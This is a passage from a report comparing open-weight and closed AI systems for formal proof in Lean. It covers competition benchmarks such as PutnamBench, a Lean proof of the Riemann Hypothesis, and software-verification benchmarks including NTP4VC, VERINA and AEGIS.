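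*OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports a similar limit with two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Leanstral. It compares a harness, in which a planner assigns tasks to separate workers and keeps notes on the results, with one long conversation in which the model can make unlimited calls to Lean. The test used 185 theorems from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. The harness raised the score of Kimi, a general model from Moonshot AI, from 36.8% to 57.3%, but raised Leanstral's only from 21.1% to 28.1%. Kimi is also a much larger model, which may explain some of the difference.

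Mistral has since trained Leanstral 1.5 to work inside repositories, which addresses this very weakness, and none of these studies tested it.

### A general planner with an open prover

*Hilbert*, a system from 2025, combines the two kinds of model. A general model plans the proof, and an open-weight prover fills in the steps. If the prover fails on a step, the general model splits it into smaller steps.

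*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports solving 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems, or 70.0%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B as the prover. Requena and colleagues list the budget as 1,840 attempts. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the planner, the system solved 88 problems, or 13.3%, only two more than the 86 Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved by itself.

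Changing the prover made much less difference. On miniF2F, the system scored 99.2% with the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model and 98.4% with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover. But the two swaps were on different benchmarks, so they don't show that the choice of prover is unimportant in general. Almost any decent prover can fill in the steps of a miniF2F proof once a strong planner has made them small enough. On PutnamBench the steps are harder, and a better prover might matter more.

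### Open-weight general models

Newer open-weight models can plan proofs, so the poor result with gpt-oss-120b doesn't mean that a programme needs a closed model for planning. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight general model, both plans the proof and writes the Lean. The work comes from the group behind Goedel-Prover-V2, but the harness doesn't use that prover.

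The method begins with a blueprint, a file of definitions and unproved lemmas that lead to the theorem. Separate runs of the model then try to prove the lemmas in parallel. Each run is given only its own lemma and the earlier results the blueprint allows it to use. When a run fails, it either proves that the lemma is false or reports where the proof stalled, and the model uses that result to revise the blueprint.

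In one case, the blueprint included the claim that every non-decreasing function f on the natural numbers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function, n ↦ nᵏ. The function that is always 0 satisfies the conditions but isn't a power function, since every power function equals 1 at n = 1. The model proved the claim false and added the missing assumption, f(1) = 1. Such repairs were common. At least one lemma turned out to be false in 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

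Chung and colleagues compared three ways of using the same model on 200 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, no tools | 32 attempts | 6.5% |
| One agent with Lean and Mathlib search | 32 attempts | 54.5% |
| Goedel-Architect | one blueprint, up to 8 revisions | 76.0% |

This comparison separates the effects of model and harness more clearly than any other in these studies. Access to Lean and a search tool accounts for 48 points, and the blueprint adds another 21.5 while using fewer tokens. On the full benchmark, with up to 16 revisions, the score was 75.6%. It rose to 88.8%, or 597 problems, with four attempts per problem and DeepSeek models also writing proofs in words to guide the blueprints. No closed model was used.

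Chung and colleagues picked nine problems, from miniF2F and two recent competitions, that their system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. After Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied a proof in words for each, the system solved all nine.

The remaining gap between open and closed general models is hard to measure. EasyProver solved 72 more PutnamBench problems with Fable 5 than Goedel-Architect did with DeepSeek, but neither group tried the other's model, so the harness could account for part of the difference. The gap also depends on the kind of work. In Klingner's study, gpt-oss-120b, the model that failed as Hilbert's planner, came just behind the Gemini and Claude leaders on miniCTX, which consists mostly of short lemmas that don't need a long plan. A verification project has many such lemmas and may be able to prove a good share of them with an open-weight general model.

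### What a small prover still offers

A strong general model doesn't need a specialised prover to do well in competition mathematics. LEAP, EasyProver and Goedel-Architect all work without one. The best remaining argument for a small prover is that it's easy to run. Klingner and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model on a single Nvidia H200 processor and the 32-billion-parameter version on two. A programme can also afford to train a model of that size on its own proofs.

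It would probably have to keep doing so, because Lean and Mathlib change often. Requena and colleagues warn that a specialised prover can quickly lose its practical value as new versions come out. General models have the same problem, as Gemini's imports show, but their developers replace them more often, and a harness can look up current names.

Kung and colleagues accept that specialised models still have some value, and suggest that a general model could do the planning while a specialised one writes the individual steps, but they left that experiment for later. Hilbert has this design and scores lower than LEAP, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the scores to show whether a specialised prover helps. A useful test would keep the same good harness and strong general model throughout, try the same lemmas once with the general model and once with a small prover, and compare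 the cost of each accepted proof. A programme with a few hundred lemmas from its own code could run that test.

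## How far apart are open and closed suppliers in mathematics?

On competition mathematics, open-weight systems have almost caught up with closed ones. In August 2025 the best open-weight prover had solved 86 PutnamBench problems, and by October 2026 one had solved 658 of the 672. But closed laboratories have moved on to formal proofs far longer than any in that benchmark, and nobody appears to have published similar work with an open-weight model.

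### Scores from August 2025 to October 2026

The table below includes HOA, a harness that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and with several open-weight general models, including Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. In HOA, one agent writes a proof and a second reviews it without seeing the first one's reasoning. The writer then has to address every objection.

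The third column describes only the language model. HOA's code is public, and Zhang and colleagues mark the system as open source even when it runs on the closed GPT-5.6. Budgets are listed after the scores where the sources give them.

| Date | System | Model weights | miniF2F | PutnamBench | IMO 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | open | 92.6%, 1,024 attempts | 13.0%, 184 attempts | – | Lin and colleagues |
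| Sept 2025 | Hilbert | closed planner, open prover | 99.2% | 462 of 660, 1,840 attempts | – | Varambally and colleagues |
| Dec 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | closed | – | 87.9% of 660, 10 processor-days per problem | – | ByteDance |
| Jan 2026 | Aleph | closed | – | 668 of 672, up to about $1,000 per problem | – | Logical Intelligence |
| Mar 2026 | LongCat-Flash-Prover | open | 97.1%, 72 attempts | 41.5%, 118 attempts | – | Wang and colleagues |
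| June 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover | open | – | 93 of 672, 2,048 attempts | – | Leang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect | open | 99.2%, 1 attempt | 508 of 672, 1 attempt | – | Chung and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect with written proofs as hints | open (closed hints on miniF2F) | 100% | 597 of 672, 4 attempts | – | Chung and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | open | 100% | 587 of 672, 8 attempts of up to 4 million tokens | – | Mistral AI |
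| Aug 2026 | Aleph | closed | – | 672 of 672, repeated runs with rising budgets | – | Logical Intelligence |
| Oct 2026 | EasyProver (Claude Fable 5) | closed | 99.6%, 1 run | 669 of 672, 1 run | 6 of 6 | Ganguly and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | HOA (GPT-5.6 Sol) | closed | – | 672 of 672 | 6 of 6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | HOA (Kimi K3) | open | – | 47 of the first 50, provisional | 6 of 6 | Zhang and colleagues |

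All the scores come from the systems' own developers. The proofs are easier to trust than the comparisons between systems. Comparator accepted the proofs by EasyProver and HOA, and Logical Intelligence sent Aleph's August results to the PutnamBench team for verification.

### Why the rows are not comparable

An attempt means something different in almost every row. For Pythagoras-Prover, it is one proof written in a single pass. For Goedel-Architect, it is a plan with up to 16 revisions on PutnamBench, and for Leanstral it can be millions of tokens with constant feedback from Lean.

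A system's score also depends heavily on its budget. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. Logical Intelligence restarted Aleph on every unsolved problem with a higher spending limit and finished the last few in an extra run, while EasyProver had a single run. EasyProver's score of 669 and Aleph's 672 therefore don't show which system would solve more on equal terms.

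Some systems also had more to work from than the formal Lean statement. Aleph could read the original English problem. Goedel-Architect used written proofs as hints to get its higher score. HOA keeps a library of lemmas from problems it has already solved, which can make later problems easier. These are all reasonable ways to build a prover, and a verification programme would want all of them, but the resulting scores measure something different from those of a system that starts each problem with only the formal statement.

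The set of problems in PutnamBench has also changed. Earlier papers used versions with about 660 problems, and later ones used 672. The 580 problems that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved are 87.9% of 660 but 86.3% of 672. Aleph also found 28 Lean statements that did not match the English problems, and all 28 corrections were accepted. The number of corrections is larger than the 27-problem gap between 669 and Goedel-Architect's latest score of 642. A system tested before the corrections may have faced statements that were false or easier than the real problem.

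Scoring rules for the 2026 olympiad also differ. HOA's developers gave a Lean proof full marks if Comparator accepted it and no marks otherwise. *Magenta* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a judge also compares the Lean proof with the solution in words and rejects the proof if it leaves out part of that solution's argument. A valid proof of the theorem could therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

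### How quickly the open side caught up

The dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. For each strong result by a closed or partly closed system on PutnamBench, one can look for the first open-weight system that did better:

| Earlier result | Date | Open-weight system that passed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 462 | Sept 2025 | Goedel-Architect, 508 (June 2026) | about 9 months |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, 580 | Dec 2025 | Goedel-Architect with hints, 597 (June 2026) | about 6 months |
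| Aleph, 637 | 22 Dec 2025 | Goedel-Architect, 642, and a newer Mistral prover, 658 (by Oct 2026) | 6 to 10 months |
| Aleph, 668 | 6 Jan 2026 | none by Oct 2026 | more than 9 months |

The 637 figure comes from Logical Intelligence. The 642 and 658 figures come from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which lists no budgets for them. Ganguly and colleagues gave 597 for Goedel-Architect in the same month, so the higher figure probably belongs to a later version. The delays are differences between publication dates, and a laboratory can hold a result back. Still, open suppliers seem to have needed six to ten months to match a given closed score on this benchmark.

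The older kind of open-weight prover contributed little to this. In June 2026 Goedel-Architect, using an open-weight general model, solved more than five times as many problems as Pythagoras-Prover, which writes whole proofs. Leanstral 1.5 is a specialised model, but it works as an agent, as Goedel-Architect does. A programme that last reviewed open-weight provers in 2025 would badly underestimate the ones it can download now.

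Fully open provers are still further behind. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover whose weights, training data and complete training process are all public, so others can rebuild it from scratch. It solves 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts, far below the less fully open Leanstral. Kripner and Straka used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, so the result mainly shows what can be done on a small academic budget.

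### What high scores hide

Once several systems solve nearly everything, the score no longer shows how hard each had to work. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on the first 50 PutnamBench problems, first with a single request to the model, then in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, and finally in HOA. The numbers of problems solved were:

| Model | Single request | Codex | HOA |
|---|---|---|---|
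| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0 | 4 | 13 |

These results are provisional. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 look almost equal in HOA, but GPT-5.6 solved 42 more problems than Kimi K3 in Codex. Kimi K3 needed the rounds of review for most of its successes, so part of the gap is now in the time and computing power required rather than in the score.

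The lower rows also show that open-weight models vary widely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as Leanstral, so few organisations could run it on their own machines. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 13 out of 50 is surprisingly low, given that Goedel-Architect solved three quarters of the full benchmark with V4 Flash, a smaller model from the same family. The two tests used different problems and budgets, but the most likely explanation is that HOA, which extends Codex, suits some models much better than others.

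Competitions held after a model was trained are a better test of its ability, because it can't have seen the solutions in training. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after every model it used had been trained. All three solutions started from a proof in words by Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four months later, Kimi K3 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in HOA, but only four in Codex. GPT-5.6 solved all six in Codex. Kimi K3's result in HOA is the strongest evidence that open-weight models have caught up on problems of this size, although it covers only six problems and comes from one research group.

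### Benchmarks with room left

FATE-H and FATE-X test abstract algebra at graduate and doctoral level. Leanstral 1.5 solved 87% of FATE-H and 34% of FATE-X, which Mistral AI calls the best results so far. The comparison includes two closed-model systems, Seed-Prover 1.5 and the minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5, but not Aleph or the harnesses built on newer models. By Mistral's own figures, then, an open-weight model was ahead of the rivals that Mistral chose. For planning, the drop from 87% to 34% matters more than that lead. Leanstral solves every miniF2F problem but fails on about two thirds of the more specialised problems in FATE-X.

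FLTEval, which uses real changes to a Lean project, is the closest of the three tests to everyday work in a repository. Leanstral 1.5 completed 28.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 43.2% within eight. Mistral compares the second figure with 39.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, without stating how many attempts Opus had. Leanstral was slightly ahead if Opus also had eight attempts, but well behind on first attempts if Opus had only one. Anthropic had also released a newer Opus by then. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that the open model is better, though it suggests the two are not far apart.

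Lean Eval has harder problems. Lean describes them as theorems that are difficult to formalise but usually already have a published proof, so a system mostly needs to turn a long known argument into Lean. Zhang and colleagues list these scores from October 2026, out of 304:

| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| HOA with GPT-5.6 | 251 |
| AxiomProver | 246 |
| Tau | 200 |
| Aristotle | 162 |
| Seed-Prover | 156 |
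| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's own result | 112 |

All of these are closed systems or use a closed model. By 23 November, AxiomProver had taken the lead on Lean's public leaderboard with 264. The theorems listed there include the existence of Milnor's exotic 7-sphere, a shape that one can deform continuously but not smoothly into an ordinary seven-dimensional sphere.

Lean Eval results also give some idea of how much solving long problems depends on persistence. On 100 of its problems, GPT-5.6 in Codex solved 34 in about 30 hours and then no more. HOA, using the same model, kept finding proofs for 150 hours and reached 63. A Lean Eval score for Kimi K3 in HOA would be more informative for a verification programme than another perfect score on PutnamBench.

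A private test would help too, since developers can't train on problems they have never seen. Epoch AI describes one called ProofBench, which has 100 problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. The company Vals AI runs it and gives every model the same search and coding tools, with up to 40 turns per problem.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The largest formal proof so far came from a closed model. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for his Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The proof has about 17 million lines, more than 2,000 times as many as the longest of Aleph's PutnamBench proofs, which has 7,598.

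The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers. Alpöge's note traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proves a related theorem by building polynomials that vanish to a high order at chosen points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing to a high order. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a long chain of transformations between certain groups of symmetries instead. He writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof.

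The Lean and Mathlib communities claim in a joint statement that both the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and its proof are correct. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the archive proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already defined it, and people read the definition to confirm that it has the usual meaning. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists Lean's official kernel among the proof checkers, along with con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. These ran on a text export of the proof.

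The certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. The archive also contains four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, much as they use the zeta function to study all primes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published separate checks of all five theorems. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. None of the five covers the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians often include in the generalised hypothesis.

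Some checks were still running when the communities issued their statement. By 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted every file individually but had not finished checking the full export. The official Comparator run on the main proof, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he was waiting for, had not finished either. Nanoda and lean4lean had accepted the proof by then, so a problem in the remaining runs would have been very surprising, but "certified in a day" doesn't mean that every check finished within a day.

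The certificate is also separate from the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute had not decided whether to award it to Alpöge, and no journal had published a complete account for human readers, IBTimes Australia reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods. Mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Masullo's draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof.

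### Other research from closed laboratories

Axiom's formalisation of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with thousands of pages, is in some ways closer to software verification. The mathematics is already known, so the difficulty, as in verifying a large program, is building a large body of definitions and lemmas that fit together. A mistake in an early definition can affect everything that depends on it.

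OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. About 42% of the main results had been formalised, and OpenAI later withdrew some of the manuscripts. A programme that accepts only kernel-checked proofs could therefore use less than half of the release. That would still be a remarkable amount of formal mathematics for one supplier to publish in a day.

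Nothing similar seems to have come from an open-weight model, perhaps partly because of money. Nobody appears to have given Kimi K3 the computing power that a large laboratory can give its own model for six weeks, so what it would do with it is unknown. The olympiad results show that the model can solve hard problems when a harness reviews its work, but not that it could keep a plan with hundreds of thousands of lemmas consistent.

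### Does a four-month lag apply to long proofs?

Epoch estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones in general. On PutnamBench, the gap was six to ten months. It may be even larger for long proofs.

One reason is that small differences in success rate compound over many lemmas. Suppose one system can prove 99% of the lemmas it meets and another can prove 95%. On a test of single lemmas, their scores differ by four percentage points. If a theorem needs 100 lemmas, and success on each is independent, the first system has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of proving them all, while the second has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real systems do better because they can split up a lemma or find a way around it. But with 819,000 theorems and lemmas, even a success rate of 99.99% would leave about 80 unproved.

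Formal proof could also help the weaker system because the kernel checks each lemma separately. A failed attempt does not affect the other lemmas, so a programme can buy more attempts or use several models on the same plan. If the plan is good enough, most of the lemmas may be easy. The gap would then depend mainly on which systems can write such a plan, and a programme could divide the work as Hilbert does.

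An average lag is also doubtful because it can only be based on models that outsiders can test. The Claude that proved the Riemann Hypothesis was an internal version. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not settle the hypothesis, although the attempt produced a smaller new result about the zeta function. Three months later it had a proof. The gap between open models and the best closed one may therefore be larger than any public comparison shows. For a programme choosing a supplier, though, the gap between open models and the closed models it can rent matters more.

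If a four-month lag holds for this kind of work, somebody should be able to produce a formal proof of similar size and difficulty with an open-weight model by about March 2027. Whether anyone does will be some evidence for or against that lag.

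## How do they compare on proofs about software?

Open-weight systems have nearly caught up with closed ones on competition problems, but closed systems lead on every software benchmark with published results for both. Part of that gap may reflect which models people have tested, since the best open-weight model tested is a small one from March 2026, and none of the comparisons below includes Leanstral 1.5 or Kimi K3.

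### One addition in Rust

The clamp theorem used Lean's whole numbers, which have no largest value. Most programs use machine integers, which do. A Rust variable of type `u64` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1, so even this function can go wrong:

```rust
pub fn add_one(value: u64) -> u64 {
    value + 1
}
```

If `value` is 2^64 − 1, the answer does not fit. A debug build stops with an error, and a release build normally continues with 0.

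Aeneas translates the function into Lean and makes the possible failure visible. The translated function returns a `Result`, which has three forms, as Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, explain. It is `ok` with a value if the program succeeds, `fail` if it would crash, and `div` if it would run forever. Slightly expanded, the translation and a theorem about it look like this:

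```lean
def add_one (value : Std.U64) : Result Std.U64 := do
  let r ← value + 1#u64
  ok r

theorem add_one_spec (value : Std.U64) (h : value.val < U64.max) :
    add_one value ⦃ r => r.val = value.val + 1 ⦄ := by
  unfold add_one
  apply WP.spec_bind (U64.add_spec (by scalar_tac))
  intro r hr
  simp only [WP.spec_ok]
  scalar_tac
```

Here `value.val` is the ordinary number that the machine integer stands for. The double brackets mean that the call ends in `ok r` and that `r` is one more than the input. The lemma `U64.add_spec` guarantees that an addition succeeds if the true sum fits into 64 bits. The first `scalar_tac`, a tactic for bounds on machine integers, uses `h` to prove that it fits. The second `scalar_tac` confirms the value of `r`.

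The theorem is false without `h`, and a prover can refute it with the input 2^64 − 1. Adding `h` makes the theorem true, but every call to `add_one` then requires a proof that its input is below the maximum.

### Loops, long statements and missing lemmas

Aeneas removes the traditional difficulty of reasoning about pointers and memory. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how Aeneas uses Rust's strict rules about which code may change a piece of data to produce Lean code without pointers or memory. Loops remain hard because proving something about one requires inventing an invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and stays true after every pass.

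Ganguly and colleagues give an example from their benchmark, AEGIS. A Rust program sorts the numbers at even positions of an array in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order, then puts them all back. Its first loop splits the numbers into two lists, and its last loop reads from those lists. Lean accepts the program as safe only with a proof that the last loop never reads past the end of either list. The invariant for the first loop is that after i steps the lists hold (i + 1)/2 and i/2 numbers, rounded down. After five steps, for example, they hold three and two.

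The program has 67 lines of Rust, its Lean translation has 281 lines, and the file with the accepted proof has 336. The proof shows only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many numbers as it received, not that the numbers are sorted.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) gives further reasons why provers trained on mathematics struggle with programs. Textbooks and online discussions contain many explanations of mathematical proofs, but hardly anyone writes down in words why a program meets its specification. Each program also defines its own functions, and Mathlib has no lemmas about them. The paper's example program finds the one number in a list that occurs once when all the others occur twice. It uses a helper called `filterlist`, and every fact about `filterlist` needs a new proof. The complete proof has six lemmas and more than 130 lines. Many of its steps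 use induction on lists, while competition problems more often need algebra.

Tool-generated statements can also be extremely long. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) collects 600 verification conditions that contain 583 basic terms on average, nested 54 levels deep. A Putnam problem usually fits in a few lines because a person wrote it for other people to read.

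### From 3% to 99.5% on verification conditions

NTP4VC, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, is the only one of the four established benchmarks here with conditions from real software projects. Half of its 600 conditions come from small programs with difficult algorithms or data structures. The other half come from C code, including parts of the Linux kernel, a memory allocator and a drone autopilot. Two widely used verification tools, Why3 and Frama-C, generated the conditions, and a program with about 800 hand-written rules translated them into Lean.

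Most of the original conditions were too easy because engineers had added hints to help conventional automatic provers. Xu and colleagues deleted the hints, which reduced the success rate of Why3's strongest automatic method on Why3's own example programs from about 99% to 62%. They then selected conditions so that this method could prove only 22% of the benchmark.

Language models did much worse. With eight attempts in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 3.00% and Goedel-Prover-V2 2.17%. The best general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, proved 1.67%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, proved 0.50% with a single attempt. Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to conventional provers, proved 18% of the same conditions in the older proof assistant Isabelle. In more than 64% of Goedel-Prover-V2's Lean proofs, the model repeated pointless steps, such as renaming an existing assumption again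 and again.

In October 2026 EasyProver, the harness around Claude Fable 5, proved 588 of the 600 conditions and showed that nine others were false, leaving three unresolved. Xu and colleagues had warned that bugs in the translation might make some conditions unprovable.

The earlier provers had to write whole proofs without tools, while EasyProver had a much newer model, feedback from Lean and helper agents. The jump from 3% to 99.5% therefore does not measure the gap between open and closed models. On a single attempt under the earlier conditions, the closed model o4-mini had no advantage. It scored 0.50%, the same as Goedel-Prover-V2 and below DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 1.67%. The missing test is a recent open-weight model in a similar harness.

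### Proved and resolved

A prover proves a task when Lean accepts a proof of the original statement. It resolves a task when it proves either the statement or its negation. The number of tasks resolved is therefore always at least as high as the number proved, and suppliers don't always make clear which one they are advertising.

A refutation can reveal a bug, but the software remains unverified until an engineer fixes the bug and a prover proves the corrected statement. A programme should therefore ask suppliers for separate counts of proofs and refutations.

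Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* advertises a score of 96.8% on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks. That score counts disproofs as well as proofs. Aristotle proved 160 of the statements (84.7%) and disproved 23, according to Shanker (2025) in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, a message to other Lean users.

Li and colleagues also found counterexamples to 23 VERINA statements. If they used the same version of the benchmark as Harmonic, at most 166 of the 189 statements were provable, and Aristotle proved 160 of them. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* lists VERINA among its leading results, and a company press release claims a score of 100%, confirmed by the benchmark's authors. That score must either include refutations or come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

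### The results side by side

Two more benchmarks test the same kind of skill. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161 problems in which a system has to write a formal specification that matches a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a program and a proof for each of 77 classical algorithms.

For the CLEVER and AlgoVeri scores in the table, Li and colleagues tested only the proof step, using programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked. For Goedel-Code-Prover, the number of tasks resolved on each benchmark is their percentage converted into a number of tasks, plus the number of counterexamples.

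| System | Weights | VERINA (189) | CLEVER (161) | AlgoVeri (77) | NTP4VC (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised provers, 128 attempts (8 on NTP4VC) | open | 15.9–24.3% proved | 23.0–25.5% proved | 19.5–23.4% proved | 2.17–3.00% proved |
| General models without tools, up to 128 attempts | open and closed | 10.6–19.6% proved | 11.2–23.6% proved | 5.2–18.2% proved | 0–1.67% proved |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 runs (March 2026) | open | 130 proved, 153 resolved | 87 proved, 97 resolved | 48 proved, 62 resolved | – |
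| Aristotle (December 2025) | closed | 160 proved, 183 resolved | – | – | – |
| Aleph (2026) | closed | 100%, split not stated | – | – | – |
| EasyProver, 1 run (October 2026) | closed | 189 resolved | 113 of 143 resolved | 77 resolved | 588 proved, 597 resolved |

The first two rows come from Li et al. and Xu et al., and the rest come from each system's own developers. EasyProver's CLEVER score covers only the 143 tasks that translate to its version of Lean.

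When models have to write complete proofs without tools, open-weight specialists do slightly better than general models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Closed systems do better only when they can search, test and revise. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar order, where agents based on Claude Code did best, Aristotle was close behind, and specialised whole-proof models were well behind.

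GPT-5.2 wrote the programs in the AlgoVeri and CLEVER tasks and people approved them, yet random testing found counterexamples to 14 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks and 10 of the 161 CLEVER tasks. In each case, the program or the specification was wrong and the reviewers had missed it. A programme that asks an AI to write software should expect similar errors, and should run quick tests on each statement before trying to prove it.

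Logical Intelligence also reports that Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, which has 100 tasks from real-world software, compared with 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These results are the best public evidence that a specialised closed system can beat a general model on realistic code, but they come from the company that makes Aleph.

### How the open-weight result came about

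Goedel-Code-Prover has only 8 billion parameters. Its main idea is to score how well a theorem has been split into lemmas. The score is zero if the split fails either of two tests. Lean must confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and each lemma must hold when a program called quickcheck tries it on up to 1,000 random inputs.

Otherwise the score measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. A program counts the operators in each statement, such as "and", "for all" or "length of". If the theorem has d operators and the lemmas have d₁, d₂ and so on, the score is

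1 − (T/d) · log(exp(d₁/T) + exp(d₂/T) + …)

or zero if this is negative. The constant T controls how much the smaller lemmas count. In the example with the single number, the theorem has 18 operators and a split produces lemmas with 7 and 8. With T = 1 the logarithm is about 8.3, which is slightly more than the size of the larger lemma, and the score is about 0.54. The model therefore gets little credit for splitting off an easy lemma if the other one is almost as complicated as the original theorem.

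Li and colleagues use this score to reward the model during training and to choose between splits on new problems. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits, depending on the benchmark, and quickcheck found a false lemma in about a third to almost half of the runs. The number of operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but it predicted well which VERINA problems the prover would solve.

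Much of the gain comes from the search procedure. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved 20.1% of VERINA when it wrote whole proofs, and 44.9% when it used Goedel-Code-Prover's search procedure without further training. Goedel-Code-Prover reached 68.8% within 32 runs, but only 29.1% in a single run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the whole-proof models didn't use equal computing budgets, so it doesn't show that a small trained model is better than a large one. A programme can still get useful results on small programs from a model that is easy to run.

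Lean itself makes the task harder. AlgoVeri contains the same 77 algorithms in Lean and in two languages, Dafny and Verus, that pass most of the proof work to conventional solvers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny and 24.7% in Verus but only 7.8% in Lean, where it had to write out the proof itself. Zhao and colleagues found that models working in Verus and Lean kept failing on errors of syntax and meaning, while in Dafny they could concentrate on the logic. *VERINA* (2025) argues instead that the fundamental challenges are largely the same in all these languages, which may be true of specifications and invariants. Goedel-Code-Prover later proved 62.3% of the Lean tasks, a higher rate than Gemini's in Dafny, but it started from finished programs and had a larger search budget.

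### AEGIS: the same prover on harder programs

EasyProver had resolved nearly everything, so Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS to provide harder tasks. A coding agent writes Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Aeneas translates them into Lean, and a program checks that the Rust and Lean versions give the same answers on every test input. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every stage. Another agent then writes properties that each program should have. EasyProver doesn't write these properties, so it can't make them easy to prove.

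From 11,533 candidate properties, Ganguly and colleagues drew a sample of 2,000. They left out those that random testing had already refuted and those that the agent had deliberately made false. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7%, and left 943 unresolved. (It didn't attempt the remaining three.)

EasyProver proved 84.1% of the properties about special cases, such as an empty input, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. Its success rate was 66.7% on programs for easy LeetCode problems and 37.6% on programs for hard ones. It failed to prove even that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error. The translation of that program has eight loops whose positions in the array depend on one another.

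Some of the 943 open statements may be false, since an AI agent wrote all of them and random testing misses rare counterexamples. EasyProver's success rate on the true ones could therefore be higher than 52.7%, and a longer time limit would presumably raise it too. Even so, the result is a useful correction to the near-perfect scores on older benchmarks, because the programs are short and a good programmer could write most of them in an afternoon.

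Ganguly and colleagues tested only EasyProver on AEGIS and left other provers to future work, so they report no open-weight score. If an open-weight prover matched EasyProver on AEGIS, that would be much better evidence of parity than another high score on VERINA.

### Finding bugs and verifying cryptography

For open-weight models, the most practical evidence comes from a search for bugs. Mistral AI used Aeneas to translate code from 57 Rust repositories, and Leanstral 1.5 guessed what the code was meant to do and wrote properties to match. The model had four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it had four more to prove the property's negation.

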